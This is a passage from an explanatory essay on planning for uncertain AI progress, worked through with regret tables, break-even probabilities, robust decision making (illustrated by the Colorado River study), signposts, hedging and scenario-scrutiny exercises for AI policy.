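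One possible reason is that counting inconsistencies discards information. Evidence can be consistent with two explanations but much more likely under one of them. For example, a model was more likely to pass the safety test in some of Anthropic's scenarios than in others.

Practice with feedback has had better results. Sellier et al. (2019) studied training games that warn players about biases, let them make mistakes and give them personal feedback. Students who had played them made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they were less likely to look only for evidence that supported their first idea. The case did not involve several long-run futures, so the study is only indirect evidence about scenario planning.

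### Adding a third plan

Some planning aids use arithmetic to show how far a choice depends on the probabilities, and don't depend on changing how people think. Suppose the organisation choosing between plans A and B also considers a plan C, which is to prepare heavily for rapid progress. C costs 50 if progress is slow, 30 if it continues and 10 if it is rapid.

Regret is the difference between what a plan costs in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have cost. The table shows regret in brackets.

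| | Slow progress (45%) | Continued progress (35%) | Rapid progress (20%) | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (90) | 34 | 90 |
| Plan B | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 30 (20) | 15.75 | 20 |
| Plan C | 50 (50) | 30 (15) | 10 (0) | 35 | 50 |

The minimax regret rule selects B, the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can be unreliable because regret depends on which plans are on the list. Adding a plan that does badly in most futures but very well in a few can change the ranking of the others. Here that could happen only if some plan had a negative cost. Even if the added plans cost 0 in every future, B's largest regret would be 30, still less than C's 50.

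A break-even calculation shows how wrong the probabilities would have to be before another plan became cheaper. Plan A saves 10 compared with B if progress is slow. It costs 25 more if progress continues and 70 more if progress is rapid. If those two futures keep their present proportions of 35 to 20, the average extra cost when progress is not slow is:

(35 × 25 + 20 × 70) ÷ 55 = 41.4

A is cheaper on average only if 10 × p is larger than 41.4 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of slow progress, so p must be above about 81%. By the same method, C beats B only if the chance of rapid progress is above about 59%, assuming the ratio between the chances of the other two futures stays the same.

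Two advisers who put the chance of slow progress at 45% and 75% could therefore agree on plan B without resolving that difference. B would also be the cheapest plan for the two groups from the end of the last section, who put the chance of fast progress at 14% and 45%. But the cost estimates deserve as much scrutiny as the probabilities. If B cost 40 when progress was slow, A would be cheaper than B once the chance of slow progress reached 51%, so the planners would have a good reason to revisit the probabilities.

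### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Robust decision making applies this approach to problems with too many futures to list in a table. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015), in *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Planners usually agree on what the future will be like, choose the best plan for it, and then check how sensitive the choice is. Under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities, that first agreement may never come. Robust decision making starts from a proposed plan instead:

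1. The people involved agree on their aims, the available options and the main uncertainties.
2. A computer simulates how the plan would perform in a very large number of futures.
3. An algorithm searches for the few conditions that best distinguish the futures in which the plan fails.
4. The planners revise the plan to deal with those conditions, compare what each version gains and loses, and test again.

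The conditions found in step 3 become the scenarios. For example, if an organisation could afford a cost of up to 35, plan A would fail unless progress was slow, and plan C would fail if progress was slow. The discussion could then focus on those failures instead of on which future was most likely.

The United States Bureau of Reclamation used the method with seven states to plan for water shortages in the Colorado River basin over 50 years. The analysts tested strategies in 24,000 futures, which combined climate projections with different levels of demand and different behaviour by future decision makers. They measured 26 kinds of result, including water supply, energy and recreation. The river's average flow over the 50 years and its driest eight-year period best explained when the existing plan would fail, and planners could monitor both.

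Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested how useful people found computer-generated scenarios. In two experiments, users preferred scenarios made simpler and more accurate by combining several uncertainties into one, but mainly when those uncertainties were similar. In interviews, experts found scenarios written by traditional methods easier to understand and more useful for defining a problem. They thought the computer-generated ones contained more relevant information and were better for making choices. The study compared ways of producing scenarios, so it can't show whether either kind leads to better decisions than a forecast.

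Most evidence about the whole method shows only that people noticed the analysis. After a 2007 RAND study of terrorism insurance, for example, a supporter of the insurance programme cited the work in the Senate and opponents called it "insidious". These reactions don't show that the study led Congress to make a better decision.

Applying the method to AI would be harder. The Colorado team had a detailed simulation of the river, and nobody has an equally well-tested model of how AI will affect employment or relations between governments. Planners can also reintroduce probabilities without noticing. A planner who prefers the strategy that succeeds in the most simulated futures treats every simulation as equally likely, and could make slow AI progress look probable by including more versions of it.

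### Waiting for a signpost

The Colorado analysis recommended strategies with near-term actions, trends to monitor and contingency actions to take if the trends changed. A signpost links a monitored trend to a contingency action, so a planner can delay an expensive commitment if the warning comes early enough.

Suppose the organisation begins with plan A and switches to B when it sees a signpost that progress is not slow. Starting late adds 5 to B's cost, so the organisation pays 20 if progress continues and 35 if it is rapid. If the signpost always appears when it should, and never when progress is slow, the expected cost is:

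0.45 × 0 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.20 × 35 = 14

That is slightly cheaper than adopting B immediately, which costs 15.75. But waiting would cost more if the late start added more than about 8, or if the organisation often missed the signpost. With a late-start cost of 5 and a 20% chance of missing the signpost and staying with plan A, the expected cost of waiting rises to 18.

A useful AI signpost needs a threshold, a person who checks it and an action that follows. "Faster progress than expected" has none of these. A company could decide that if a model completes a month-long engineering project without help, the head of safety will move ten staff to a specified project within two weeks.

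Forecasts can give earlier warning than the events themselves. For *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute chose about twenty important indicators and wrote questions about government policies and cooperation between leading laboratories that could affect those indicators. A team could act when the forecast probability of such an event passed an agreed level. These forecasts would be weak triggers, because only five or six people answered each question on average and the organisers warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

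### Can a planner hedge too much?

Preparing for several futures can spread people and money so thinly that none of the preparations works. Suppose a safety team has 12 researchers and three possible projects, each useful in a different future and each needing at least eight people to produce anything. If the team puts four people on each, it will achieve nothing in any future. Putting eight or more on the project for the most likely future would help if that future arrived.

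Small hedges also add up. A team that spends 5% of its time on each of ten unlikely futures has only half its time left for its main work. Planners can reduce the problem by looking for work that is useful in several futures, such as better testing, before adding projects that help in only one.

The objection is stronger against splitting effort than against choosing a robust option such as Plan B, because the organisation can commit everything to that single plan. Plan B costs 10 more than A under slow progress and 20 more than C under rapid progress. An acceptable result in every future may not be enough for a company that can survive only by being first in one particular future. A government responsible for a whole population has more reason to accept the extra cost.

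### AI exercises and scenario scrutiny

A tabletop exercise is a discussion or role-playing game in which people act out a developing situation. The AI Futures Project runs one in which participants pursue the goals of their assigned roles. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped host a different kind of event in spring 2025, a full day of scenario exercises with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on that day.

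In these exercises, unlike in written scenarios such as the British government's, participants have to respond to one another. An official who expects a rival to accept an agreement may discover that the person playing the rival has good reasons to break it. But the players can draw only on their own beliefs about how governments and AI systems would behave. If they all expect a race, they will probably produce one, and the memorable result could strengthen that expectation.

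People also produce fewer ideas in a group than the same people would working alone, because they can't develop their own ideas while discussing someone else's. Parker's remedy, reported in Maven's Notebook, is to have everyone write down ideas individually before the group discusses the combined list.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), the AI Futures Project challenged people who write policy to write a plausible story in which their proposal makes the world better, repeatedly asking what would happen next. They should also check whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests, and explain why if anyone is not.

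The post gives several examples of weaknesses this could expose. A plan to retrain office workers whose jobs AI has taken may assume that AI can't do the new jobs. A plan to beat China to AGI may not cover how to use the lead afterwards. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm might prevent some careless product releases but have little effect on a company deciding whether to keep using a dangerous system internally while a rival is two months behind.

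The best evidence that scenario scrutiny can change plans comes from the project's own work. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, the team realised that the agreement would need ways to check compliance that did not yet exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop them, and also changed its current policy priorities. An ordinary critical review might also have found this gap, since verifying agreements is a familiar problem in arms control.

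A reader of the post objected to the test of self-interest, arguing that some leaders act on pride or impulse, so a story in which every country follows its interests may be less realistic than one in which an insult changes national policy. The project allows people to act against their interests if the writer explains why, but impulsive acts are hard to predict and easy to leave out.

The project also acknowledges that writers may become too attached to their scenario, and that one story in which a policy works doesn't show that the policy is good overall. It recommends policies that would work in many plausible futures and is writing several scenarios itself. It could easily add a step suggested by Hirt and Markman's results, in which the same author also writes a plausible story where the policy fails. This might stop the first story from raising the author's confidence, although nobody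 has tested it on people who write AI policy.

None of these AI exercises appears to have had a published evaluation with a comparison group. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues see a pressing need for evidence that tools for thinking about the future work, and they say the pandemic made that need more urgent. A trial of scenario scrutiny would not be difficult. Researchers could give policy staff the same flawed proposal and randomly assign them to spend the same amount of time writing a scenario, doing a premortem or reviewing the proposal in the usual way. Independent judges, unaware of which method each person had used, could then count the serious flaws found and compare the revised proposals.
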